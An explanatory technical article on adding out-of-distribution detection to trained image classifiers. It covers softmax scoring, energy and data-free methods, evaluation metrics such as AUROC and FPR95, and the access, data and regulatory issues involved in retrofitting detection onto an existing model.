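# Adding out-of-distribution detection to a trained model by fine-tuning

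## What out-of-distribution detection does and how it is measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means recognising when a machine-learning model has received an input unlike the data it learned from. Inputs like the training data are called in-distribution (ID). An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, so an OOD input is usually a picture that belongs to none of them. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the field, gives the example of a food classifier whose users sometimes upload selfies. An ordinary classifier labels the selfie as some kind of food, but one with OOD detection would reject it or pass it to a person.

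### Why an ordinary classifier always answers

A neural classifier first turns an input into a list of raw scores, one for each class. These are the logits. A function named softmax then converts the logits into probabilities. It raises the number e to the power of each logit, which makes every value positive, and divides each value by the total:

p(y | x) = exp(f_y(x)) / Σ_i exp(f_i(x))

Here f_y(x) is the logit for class y on input x, and the sum runs over all of the model's classes. Dividing by this sum makes the probabilities add up to one over those classes for any input.

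A model trained only to distinguish cats from dogs can assign a high probability to "cat" when shown an airplane. If the airplane produces a logit of 4 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", softmax gives about 95% for "cat". The denominator has no term for "neither", so the two probabilities sum to 1 and the larger cannot fall below 50%. Softmax also depends only on the difference between the logits, so values of −4 and −7 would give the same 95%. The figure therefore means "far more cat than dog", which is a much weaker statement than "probably a cat".

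In principle the network could learn to give airplanes equal logits, but ordinary training never rewards it for doing so. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the cat-dog model to explain that an airplane can get a confident label if it shares some feature that separates cats from dogs, even though it looks like neither. The exponential makes this worse by turning a small gap between logits into a large gap between probabilities. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and it gave its top class a probability of 91% on average.

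### From a score to a detector

A probability of 91% on noise is still informative if real digits tend to get 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the top probability tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on inputs the model classifies correctly, and they proposed using it as a detection score. This score, the maximum softmax probability (MSP), is still the baseline researchers compare newer scores to.

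Turning a score into a detector requires a threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark, gives the general rule that a detector flags the input x as OOD if S(x) ≥ λ and otherwise treats it as ID. S is any score that should be higher for OOD inputs, and λ is the threshold. MSP should be lower for OOD inputs, so the rule uses its negative.

Setting λ takes only ID data. The developer runs the model over ID inputs that played no part in training, sorts them by MSP, and finds the value that 95% of them exceed. If that value is 0.62, the detector flags anything with an MSP below 0.62 and lets the classifier's answer stand for the rest. About one ID input in twenty will trigger a false alarm, by construction. How many OOD inputs the detector catches is another matter, and no amount of ID data will settle it. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based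 Out-of-distribution Detection*, show a photograph of a house number to which a classifier of animals and vehicles gave an MSP of 0.99. One of the model's own ID images got 1.0. Almost any usable threshold would let both through. (Their remedy, the energy score, works from the logits directly.)

The choice of threshold trades false alarms against misses, so researchers prefer a metric that does not depend on it. The standard one is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged, across all thresholds. The AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher OOD score than a random ID input, with ties counting half.

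Suppose four ID images have MSPs of 0.99, 0.97, 0.90 and 0.60, and two OOD images have MSPs of 0.80 and 0.55. The OOD image has the lower MSP in seven of the eight ID–OOD pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%. A perfect detector scores 100%, and random guessing scores 50% on average. On real data, Hendrycks and Gimpel measured an AUROC of 95% for MSP when the ID images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as bird and truck, and the OOD images were photographs of scenes. They measured 85% when the ID images were handwritten digits and the OOD images were letters from printed typefaces.

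### Near, far and merely changed

These results depend heavily on which OOD inputs the tester picks. Near-OOD inputs closely resemble the ID data, while far-OOD inputs clearly differ from it. For a classifier of plant diseases, *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026) treats flowers as near-OOD and cars and surface textures as far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues put other everyday objects, such as bottles and apples, in the near group, and digits, textures and scenes in the far group. Near-OOD inputs are usually harder to detect. On ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in a thousand classes, Zhang and colleagues measured an AUROC for MSP of 76.02% on near-OOD images and 85.23% on far-OOD ones.

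Studies differ a good deal in what they mean by near-OOD and far-OOD, as Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to separate the two by meaning with a thousand classes, so for ImageNet-1K they grouped the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Near-OOD is therefore harder by definition there. Anthony, Liang and colleagues also found cases where resemblance makes detection easier. On a skin-lesion classifier, one common detector picked out red ink marks, which look somewhat like the lesions, much more easily than black ones.

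The ink marks are a different case, because the lesion in the photograph still belongs to one of the model's classes. Researchers distinguish semantic shift, where a new class appears, from covariate shift, where a familiar class appears under changed conditions. In a driving example from *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024), a bicycle is a semantic shift for a system that has never seen one, while familiar cars at night are a covariate shift.

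Most work on OOD detection aims to detect only new classes. A blurry photo of a dog still belongs to a known class, so a good classifier should still label it as a dog. Existing detectors handle such images poorly. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and re-collected pictures of known classes to the ID side of the ImageNet-1K test, the near-OOD AUROC of MSP fell from 76.02% to 60.79%, and its far-OOD AUROC fell from 85.23% to 72.32%. If a detector does fairly well on clean test images, many of the images it flags in use may therefore still be known classes photographed in bad weather or with a poor camera. Sometimes the operator wants this. Yang and colleagues accept that in high-risk uses such as medical imaging, it may be better for a model to reject any input that departs from its training data. Somebody has to decide before testing whether such images should be flagged,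 because that determines which flags count as errors.

### Two metrics named FPR95

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a deployed detector uses only one. Papers therefore also report FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%, where lower is better. The name refers to two different metrics, because papers differ on whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution inputs count as "positive".

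*Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018), which proposed training a classifier on example outliers, treats OOD inputs as positive. It sets the threshold so that the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs, and its FPR95 is the share of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD. Liu and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, so their threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs and their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly accepted as ID. The choice of positive class changes FPR95 but not AUROC.

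The Outlier Exposure paper reports 34.9% for MSP on CIFAR-10, and the energy paper reports 51.04%. These figures can't be compared, because they measure different errors on different OOD test sets.

*Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) drew attention to this mismatch, but it persists. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) counted ID as positive, while version 1.5 of the benchmark counts OOD as positive. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) uses the Outlier Exposure convention, while *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the energy one. *GOLD* (2025) defines the metric one way and explains it the other way in the same paragraph.

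The Outlier Exposure convention measures the rate of false alarms when a detector catches nearly all OOD inputs. Its threshold depends on those inputs, which developers don't have before deployment. The energy convention measures the share of OOD inputs that get past a threshold developers can set in advance from ID data. Under both conventions, a detector no better than chance scores 95%, not 50%. Li and colleagues, who use the energy convention, found that detectors using scores computed from the logits averaged more than 60% across 14 models trained on ImageNet-1K. This is better than chance, but the detectors still missed most of the OOD images.

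An average over several OOD sets can also hide large differences between them. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a refinement of MSP proposed in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), with a single threshold that accepted 95% of the ID images (CIFAR-10). The detector missed 4.3% of the OOD images from Tiny ImageNet, 11.4% from LSUN (a set of scenes) and 50.9% from SVHN (photographs of house numbers), which *OpenOOD v1.5* classes as far-OOD, the supposedly easy group. The false-alarm rate was 5% for all three sets because, at a fixed threshold, it depends only on the ID scores.

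### What the figures mean when OOD inputs are rare

None of these metrics accounts for how common OOD inputs are, and OOD inputs may be rare in deployment. Suppose a classifier receives 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. The threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so the detector wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 false alarms. With an FPR95 of 20% in the energy convention, it also catches 80 of the 100 OOD inputs. About 14% of its 575 alarms are therefore correct.

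Now suppose a better method halves the FPR95 to 10%. The detector catches 90 OOD inputs instead of 80. The 495 false alarms stay exactly where they were, because the threshold still rejects 5% of ID inputs. Anyone who has to look through the alarms will barely notice the improvement. In the Outlier Exposure convention the same fall from 20% to 10% has a quite different effect:

| Convention | FPR95 | OOD inputs caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
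|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 20% | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Energy | 10% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| Outlier Exposure | 20% | 95 | 1,980 | 5% |
| Outlier Exposure | 10% | 95 | 990 | 9% |

An operator who finds 495 false alarms too many has to move the threshold. Accepting 99% of ID inputs would cut false alarms to 99, but the detector would miss more OOD inputs. The developer can't tell from FPR95 how many more, and so has to measure the detector again at the threshold the operator will use.

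Test sets tend to make a detector's alarms look more reliable than they would be when OOD inputs are rare. Hendrycks and colleagues tested with one OOD input for every five ID inputs. At that ratio, about 76% of the alarms from the detector in the first row of the table would be correct. *What Information Matters?* (2026) warns that AUROC can also look over-optimistic when OOD inputs are rare. Plain accuracy is even more misleading, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out. In the example, a detector that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate, while the one that catches 80 of the 100 OOD inputs would be only about 95% accurate. Some papers therefore also report the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which reflects the mix of ID and OOD inputs. Its value thus depends on the mix in the test set, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) reports it separately for each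 share of OOD inputs.

### Three routes to a detector

A developer can get a detection score in three ways. A post-hoc method, such as MSP, the simplest, computes the score from a trained model without changing its weights. Fine-tuning continues training from the existing weights with an objective that pushes the scores of ID and OOD inputs apart. It is usually short and uses a small learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Retraining trains a replacement model from scratch with the detection objective included. The same score can be used in more than one of these ways. For example, Liu and colleagues apply the energy score to an unchanged classifier and also fine-tune a classifier to widen the energy gap between ID and OOD inputs.

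Published comparisons often don't separate fine-tuning from retraining. Anthony and colleagues divide methods that use the classifier itself into "post-hoc" and "ad-hoc" ones, with "ad-hoc" covering any method that alters the model's training or architecture. *OpenOOD v1.5* has a similar category, "training methods". Its standard recipe for CIFAR models in this category was 100 passes through the data from fresh weights, with a learning rate starting at 0.1. For ImageNet-1K, where no official trained model was available, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned an existing one for 30 passes at a learning rate of 0.001. Both kinds of result appear in the same table, so a reader who wants to know what fine-tuning achieves has to check how each model was trained.

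## Why detection is added to models that already exist

Two of these three routes, post-hoc scoring and fine-tuning, start from a finished classifier. Adding detection to such a model is called retrofitting. Developers have several technical and legal reasons to retrofit, but the evidence for them is uneven. Researchers have measured how badly an accurate classifier can do at detection. Papers on detection tend to assert, without measuring, how often developers have to work with a finished model, and they use this as their motivation.

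### Accuracy comes first

Developers normally measure a classifier's accuracy on test images that all belong to one of its classes. Gupta, Balia and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, write that developers still build most models assuming that training and test data come from the same distribution. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* describes deployed systems similarly. Both statements motivate the work that follows, and neither is based on a count of real systems.

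A developer who checks only a model's accuracy can miss that it detects out-of-distribution inputs poorly. The plant-disease classifier in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on the separate classes) of 93.4%. With MSP as the detection score, the same model had an AUROC of 77.5% on textures, 48.2% on cars and 41.5% on flowers. The last two figures are worse than chance, meaning that the model gave a car or a flower a higher top probability than a leaf more often than not.

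The problem tends to appear after deployment, when people send kinds of input that the test set didn't include. Hendrycks and colleagues mention unknown diseases, new astronomical phenomena and failing sensors. Gupta and colleagues mention new families of malware and self-driving cars in unfamiliar cities. These are illustrations rather than reported incidents, but they show why training data can't cover every case, since nobody can collect images of a disease that no doctor has described.

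Other cases are easier to foresee, such as the selfies sent to a food classifier, but a team still learns what its users actually send only after release. A deployed classifier accumulates unlabelled inputs, some ID and some OOD, which researchers call wild data. Some of the best data for building a detector therefore arrives after the model is finished.

### Other people's weights and lost recipes

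Many teams, including some that research OOD detection, build on weights that someone else trained. The plant-disease classifier began as a ResNet-18, a standard image network, pretrained on ImageNet. Hendrycks and colleagues trained most of their image classifiers themselves, but for Places365, a set of 1.8 million photographs of scenes, they fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 with outliers. These examples show that reuse is ordinary in research, but they are not evidence of how common it is in industry.

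The plant-disease researchers had their own leaf images and could have retrained their classifier at any time, but a developer who receives only a finished classifier is much more constrained. Wu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assume this situation and call it a "practical constraint", though they offer it as a motivation and do not measure how many developers face it. Their method tunes the classifier for 10 passes on ID images and altered copies of them, so it needs some ID data as well as the weights.

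A team may also be unable to recreate a model it owns. Doing so requires the exact training images, the way they were cropped and cleaned, the learning-rate schedule and the software versions. Some of this may be lost if the engineer who trained the model has left and kept poor notes. Even with all of it, a model retrained from a new random start will disagree with the original on some inputs. This argument is based on engineering judgment rather than measurement, as is the remark by Gupta and colleagues that retraining from scratch whenever new data appears is expensive and slow.

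### Software that relies on the present outputs

Replacing a model with a better one can still cause problems, because other programs may depend on the old model's outputs. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an issue paper for the think tank CERRE, describes a hypothetical hospital with several AI systems from different vendors. One system estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Another monitors patients on the ward afterwards and sets tighter alarm thresholds for those the first system rated high-risk. The first vendor then recalibrates its model on newer data, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. The ward system may now perform worse, even though it hasn't changed, because its vendor validated it on the old risk scores.

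This is a reason to keep the existing model, but also to avoid fine-tuning it carelessly. Suppose a clinic sends every scan with a top probability below 0.80 to a doctor. Fine-tuning with outliers might lower many of these probabilities even if it doesn't change the predicted class of any scan. Some scans that used to get 0.85 would now get 0.75, so the doctor would have more scans to read. A post-hoc detector avoids this if it leaves the original outputs unchanged and reports its score separately.

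### Changing an approved medical device in the United States

The law can be another reason to leave a model alone. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices that contain AI, and a manufacturer that later wants to modify one significantly may have to make a new marketing submission. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can avoid making a new submission for every change, as the consultancy McDermott+ explains in *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices*. The article covers the December 2024 version of the guidance, and another final version followed in August 2025.

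According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a change control plan should have three parts: a description of the modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the marketing submission. If it accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes described there without another submission. For OOD detection, a manufacturer might specify the outlier images it will fine-tune on, how much accuracy the model may lose, and the test images it will use to judge the updated model.

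The arrangement suits manufacturers that anticipated the need for detection. But a company might learn only after approval that its chest X-ray model gives confident diagnoses for X-rays of hands. If its plan doesn't mention detection, the plan won't cover the fix. The company would then have to work out whether adding detection requires a new submission, as some modifications still do (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

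### Changing a high-risk system in the European Union

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. These include AI in products that need a third-party safety assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed purposes, such as hiring and law enforcement. The provider, usually the company that puts the system on the market, must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets requirements such as accuracy, robustness and human oversight. *Article 43* requires a new assessment if a system that has been through this procedure undergoes a "substantial modification".

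According to Schnurr, a change is substantial if the initial assessment did not foresee or plan it and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. Adding OOD detection normally does not alter the purpose, but fine-tuning could plausibly affect compliance if it made the model less accurate for one group of patients. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, which explains the rule, refers to changes that "may affect" compliance and gives a change of software architecture as an example.

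An exemption covers systems that continue to learn after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance and documented them. The recital describes this learning as automatic adaptation, so a single round of fine-tuning by an engineer seems a poor fit. A provider that expects to add detection later would do better to describe the change in its initial assessment, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes foreseen in that assessment.

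The high-risk requirements are not yet in application. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market before the relevant date stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly from that date on. (Those intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

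This makes the timing of a retrofit important. A company that released a classifier of job applications in 2026 could fine-tune it in early 2027 and keep the exemption. The same fine-tuning in 2028 might end the exemption, and the company would then have to meet all of the high-risk requirements. Neither the amended article nor the recital on it mentions fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether a short round would count as a significant change of design.

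Anyone who substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system becomes its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties. This could happen to a hospital that fine-tunes a vendor's classifier. But the amended Act requires the original provider to help the new one, for example with technical documentation, information about known failure modes and targeted access for testing.

### Why a separate detector is not automatically exempt

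Rules like these give developers a reason to keep an approved model rather than replace it, and also to leave its weights unchanged. With a separate detector, the classifier still makes the predictions that the regulator or the provider assessed. Schnurr cites the Commission's general guide to EU product rules, under which a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. Accuracy results for an unchanged classifier should therefore remain valid. After fine-tuning, every prediction comes from new weights, so the developer has to measure accuracy again even if few predictions have changed.

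When a hospital uses an approved device to read scans, the approval covers the whole system, and adding a detector that withholds answers changes what the system does. At the usual threshold, the detector accepts 95% of ordinary scans, so one in twenty goes to a radiologist instead of getting an automatic result. If the hospital has too few radiologists, some patients will wait longer than they did with the approved device.

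Schnurr suggests that official guidance should include a typology of changes that can alter a system's risks. The proposed list includes fine-tuning on different data, reconfiguring input and output filters, and changing safety thresholds. An OOD detector could easily fall under either of the last two. This is one scholar's proposal, and in June 2026 the EU's AI Office was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification. Until this is settled, a provider can't assume that a detector is exempt from assessment just because the classifier's weights are unchanged. The least intrusive option is a detector that only records its scores. The provider could use the scores to estimate how often unusual inputs arrive, but the classifier would still label those inputs.

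### When to wait for the next model

Retrofitting makes much less sense if a new model is due soon, because the team can include detection in that model's training from the start. Hendrycks and colleagues mainly fine-tune existing classifiers in their experiments, but they note that training from scratch with outliers can give even better results. The new model will also need its own tests and, where the law requires it, its own approval. One round of checks can cover both its classifier and its detector, whereas retrofitting the old model would require a separate round for a few months of use.

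Training a new classifier also allows more design choices. One simple way to detect OOD inputs is to add a "none of these" class and train it on labelled outliers. In the plant-disease study, adding this class to the finished classifier would have disrupted the features it had learned, so the study trained the six-class version from the ImageNet weights instead. A team that wants to change the list of classes anyway has little reason to keep the old classifier.

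Frequent updates also weaken the case for an elaborate retrofit. Gupta and colleagues, who tested more than 450 combinations of continual-learning and OOD detection methods, point out that continual learning can significantly alter the internal representations that detectors use. A detector fitted to one version of a model may therefore not suit the next. The problem is worse if a vendor controls the updates. Schnurr describes a vendor that replaces the model underlying a hiring tool with a newer one. A customer that had fine-tuned its own copy for detection would have to forgo the upgrade or repeat the fine-tuning.

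However, waiting for a new model leaves the old one without OOD detection in the meantime. If the 10,000 inputs of the earlier example arrived every day, the classifier would treat 9,000 OOD inputs as familiar over a 90-day wait. A post-hoc detector that caught 80 of every 100, as in that example, would catch about 7,200 of them but also raise about 44,600 false alarms. If each missed input could harm a patient, the detector may be worth the false alarms, and the team could add it now and still build a better one into the new model. If the wait is only a week, there would be 700 OOD inputs, and for a food classifier it would be reasonable to do nothing until the new model arrives.

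## What access to the model and its data is required

A team's access to a model limits which methods it can use to retrofit it. A hospital that only sends scans to a vendor's server and receives diagnoses can't fine-tune the model. The vendor has the weights but may have deleted the training scans, so access to a model doesn't guarantee access to its data. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) uses the term "outside-the-box access" for access to training data, documentation and similar material.

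Researchers use the common names for levels of model access inconsistently. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić et al., 2023) classes the energy score as a "black-box" method, but under the definitions in *Adapting in the Dark* (2026) it would be "gray-box" because it needs logits. "White-box" only sometimes includes permission to change the weights. It is safer to list what the developer can obtain than to rely on these names.

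### From labels to weights

A developer who can see only the predicted label has no score to compare with a threshold, because the label "cat" is the same whether the picture showed a cat or an airplane. The developer can still build a detector that doesn't use the classifier, for example from in-distribution images and a separate pretrained network.

Class probabilities are enough to compute MSP and entropy, which measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes. *Adapting in the Dark* examines commercial services such as Google Cloud Vision and treats access to class probabilities alone as the realistic case. Providers often hide the logits to make the model harder to steal.

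Hiding the logits rules out the energy score. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

log p(y | x) = f_y(x) + E(x)

where E(x) is the energy, minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits. Nobody can work out the energy from the probabilities alone. In the earlier cat-dog example, the two pairs of logits that both gave 95% for "cat" have very different energies: −4.05 for 4 and 1, and 3.95 for −4 and −7. The energy score would rate the second input as much more likely to be OOD, while MSP could not tell the two apart.

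*Adapting in the Dark* also lists temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before softmax, as an operation that needs logits. But the logarithms of the probabilities work too, because they differ from the logits only by an amount that is the same for every class, which softmax cancels. This requires the probability of every class to enough decimal places, so it fails if a service rounds 0.00003 to zero.

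A developer can also learn more from probabilities by sending more queries. *Perturb-and-Compare Approach for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples in Constrained Access Environments* (Lee, Byun and colleagues, 2024) proposes MixDiff for this situation. MixDiff blends the input with another image, does the same to a few known images of the predicted class, and compares the model's uncertainty on the blended images. If the model has mistaken a train for a bus, blending tends to remove the train's resemblance to a bus, whereas a real bus stays more recognizable. In tests on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, entropy with MixDiff used only probabilities and did better than a competing score that had access to logits. The drawback is that each blended copy of the input requires another call to the service.

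The next level is access to internal features, the lists of numbers that a network's layers produce before the logits. A detector can compare the features of a new input with those of known images. Developers who can read the weights can also compute the gradients that ODIN uses, which show how the output would respond to a small change in the input.

To fine-tune the model, the developer must be able to change its weights and choose the training objective. A vendor's fine-tuning service may therefore not be enough. If it accepts only inputs paired with a correct class, the developer cannot train the model to assign equal probabilities to all classes on outliers.

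### How much data each method needs

Every detector needs some ID inputs, if only to set the threshold. These inputs don't need class labels, and a few OOD inputs among them do little harm. Suppose a developer logs 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD, and sets the threshold to flag the 500 with the lowest MSP. If those 500 include all of the OOD inputs, the detector flags 400 of the 9,900 ID inputs, or 4.0%, and if they include none, it flags 5.1%. Both rates are close to the intended 5%. A log in which half the inputs were OOD would be much less reliable.

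Sample size matters more. A threshold that flags five of 100 in-distribution inputs could easily have a false-alarm rate between 2% and 10% on new ones. If it flags 50 of 1,000, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6%.

A small labelled sample lets a detector compare inputs class by class. *Prototype Fusion* (2026) passes such a sample through the unchanged network and builds a prototype (a typical set of features) for each class at several layers. Retraining and standard fine-tuning usually draw on the full labelled training set. Retraining doesn't need the old weights, so a customer with its own labelled data could replace a model it can only query.

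| Method | Access to the model | ID data, besides a sample for the threshold | Outliers for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP or entropy | Probabilities | None | No |
| MixDiff | Probabilities, with repeated queries | A few labelled inputs per class | No |
| Energy score | Logits | None | No |
| Comparison with known features | Internal features | A labelled sample or the training set | No |
| Data-free scores | Some or all weights, read-only | None | No |
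| Added detector trained on generated images | All weights, read-only | None | Generated from the model |
| Standard fine-tuning | Weights that the developer can change | Labelled training data | Yes |
| Fine-tuning towards the original outputs | Weights that the developer can change | Unlabelled inputs | Yes |
| Retraining | None | Full labelled training set | Depends on the method |

### Why fine-tuning needs labelled ID data

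Outlier Exposure combines the ordinary classification loss on labelled ID data with a penalty for confident predictions on outliers. Without the classification loss, a model could minimise the penalty by giving every class equal probability on every input, for example with all last-layer weights and biases set to zero. The five-class plant-disease model would then give every leaf, car and flower 20% for each class. Accuracy would fall to chance, and MSP would be the same for all inputs, giving an AUROC of 50%. The classification loss prevents this by penalising the model when it assigns a low probability to a labelled leaf's correct class.

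Energy fine-tuning shows why ID inputs need labels. The loss that Liu and colleagues use also lowers the energy of ID inputs, which requires no labels and would stop the model from treating everything as OOD. But the model could lower the energy of every leaf by raising its logit for "rust". Detection might then look excellent even though the model diagnosed every leaf with rust. To prevent this, the training data must specify which logit should be high for each leaf.

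Methods that avoid a separate outlier collection can still need labels. *Out-of-distribution Detection by Cross-class Vicinity Distribution of In-distribution Data* (Zhao, Cao and Lin, 2022) makes outliers by blending training images from different classes, so it needs labels to choose which images to blend, as well as to preserve performance on the original classification task. WOODS learns from unlabelled wild data, but it also needs labelled in-distribution inputs because it limits the classification loss on them.

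Labels are unnecessary if the original task has none. For example, a language model that predicts the next word gets its targets from the text itself. Hendrycks and colleagues also use no labels for models that estimate an input's probability. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) notes that researchers often call detection without in-distribution class labels "unsupervised".

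*Beyond Toy Benchmarks* used 8,527 labelled leaf images and 1,600 outliers for energy fine-tuning of the plant-disease classifier. It set aside another 2,508 leaf images and 400 outliers for validation, and used their median energies to choose the targets for the energy loss. A developer who has only the model's weights and outliers would lack the leaf images, which made up most of the data.

### What standard fine-tuning takes for granted

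To fine-tune the model, the developer also needs to know how to prepare the inputs. Liu and colleagues normalise pixel values with settings that depend on the type of network. If the developer guesses these settings wrongly, the leaf images will be too dark or have shifted colours, and fine-tuning will partly adapt the model to the mistake. The outliers need the same preparation as the leaf images, because if all the leaf images are sharp and all the outliers are enlarged thumbnails, the model may learn to detect blur.

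The outliers must also contain none of the model's classes. *Self-Supervised Anomaly Detection by Self-Distillation and Negative Sampling* (2022) points out that Outlier Exposure assumes this and that people have to remove any overlap. Otherwise, a dog picture among the outliers teaches a dog classifier to be unsure about dogs. Liu and colleagues removed from their outlier collection every image that also appeared in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (a similar set with a hundred classes). This removes duplicates, but other photographs of the same kinds of object could remain.

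Validation requires inputs that the model has never seen. Models tend to be more confident on their training images, so a threshold that accepts 95% of those will usually reject more than 5% of new ones. Someone who receives a finished model may not know which public images its maker used, but can avoid this problem by collecting new images after the model was trained. Some methods that never change the weights also need OOD inputs for validation. Jelenić and colleagues mention several post-hoc methods that use them to choose their settings. Those inputs should not appear in the final test.

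Finally, the developer needs permission to reuse the data and to modify the weights. For example, patients may have agreed to let their scans be used in only one study, and a licence to run a model doesn't necessarily allow the customer to alter it. Whether a regulator will accept the changed model is a separate question.

### Replacing training data that are gone

A team may have deleted its training data, never received it, or lost the right to use it. The most direct substitute is a small sample of new data. This sample reflects what users send now, including pictures from newer cameras, but it may contain few examples of rare classes. Powdery mildew makes up 8% of the images in the plant-disease study, so a random sample of 100 would contain about eight. That is probably enough to detect a catastrophic loss of accuracy on powdery mildew, but it is little help in preserving accuracy on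 that class during fine-tuning.

If labels are missing, the original model can supply targets. The developer keeps a frozen copy, runs it on unlabelled ID inputs, and trains the new version to reproduce its probabilities (distillation) while also learning from outliers. Distillation copies the original's mistakes, but it also helps preserve probabilities that other software relies on.

Distillation is risky when the unlabelled inputs come straight from deployment. If the original model classifies a selfie as "pizza" with 97% confidence, the fine-tuned model learns to do the same, which is the behaviour the team wants to remove. The team should therefore screen the inputs first, at least roughly.

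*Soft Labeling Affects Out-of-Distribution Detection of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that Outlier Exposure often lowers accuracy, and that soft labels, which spread some probability over several classes, prevent this drop. This indirectly suggests that full probabilities can be good training targets, but a team relying on the original model's outputs alone should still check accuracy on a few hundred hand-labelled inputs.

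#### Generating data from the model

If no inputs are available, a developer can try to generate some from the model's weights. *Distilling the Unknown to Unveil Certainty* (Zhao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) starts with random noise and changes it over 1,000 steps to make the classifier increasingly confident in a chosen class. It keeps the image from every step and treats the early ones as OOD and the late ones as ID. The training target for each image mixes the original model's probabilities with equal probabilities for all classes. At step t, the original model's share is (t/1,000)^10, which is about 0.1% at step 500 and 35% at step 900.

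A second network is trained on these images and provides the detection score, while the original still predicts the class. On a standard ImageNet-1K model, this detector had an average AUROC of 86.87% without using any training data, compared with 82.05% for MSP. A version that used the training data reached 87.32%, but the data-free version did better on the hardest near-OOD set, with 73.56% against 68.84%.

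However, the second network would be a poor replacement for the original. Trained only on generated images, it reached 72.3% accuracy on ImageNet-1K, compared with 77.2% for the version that used real data. A small network trained on the same images had an AUROC of only 63.5%, so the second network also needs to be large, and a team using the method should expect to run two full-sized networks on every input.

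Many image networks retain statistics about their training data in batch normalisation layers, which rescale features and store running averages of them from training. *Neural Mean Discrepancy for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2021) found that the average features of OOD batches consistently deviate more from these stored averages than those of ID batches. *Detecting Out-of-distribution Examples via Class-conditional Impressions Reappearing* (Chen, Qu and colleagues, 2023) uses the stored averages to generate 2,500 images for each class, then compares the features of a new input with those of the generated images for its predicted class.

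With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, Chen and colleagues' detector averaged an AUROC of 97.48% over seven OOD sets, against 94.78% for the energy score. It did less well on CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, at 91.13%. They also gave their generated images to three detectors designed for real training data. On three of the OOD sets, these detectors averaged 46.1%, 65.4% and 87.1%, while their own method reached 98.9%. Generated images are therefore not a general replacement for the training set, and a developer who uses them for ordinary fine-tuning is likely to have problems. Networks without batch normalisation, including many transformers, don't store its averages.

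#### Scores that need no data

Other methods don't generate anything. ClaFR, introduced by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) in *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, uses only an input's features and the weights of the last layer, which turn features into logits. It finds the directions in feature space that these weights respond to most strongly. It then scales every feature vector to the same length and scores each input by the length of the part of its vector that lies along those directions. OOD inputs tend to score lower.

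Without using training data, ClaFR averaged an AUROC of about 89% over five OOD sets on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50. The best method that uses training data reached 87%, and MSP reached 82%. With MobileNet, a smaller network, ClaFR's lead over the next-best method shrank to less than one percentage point.

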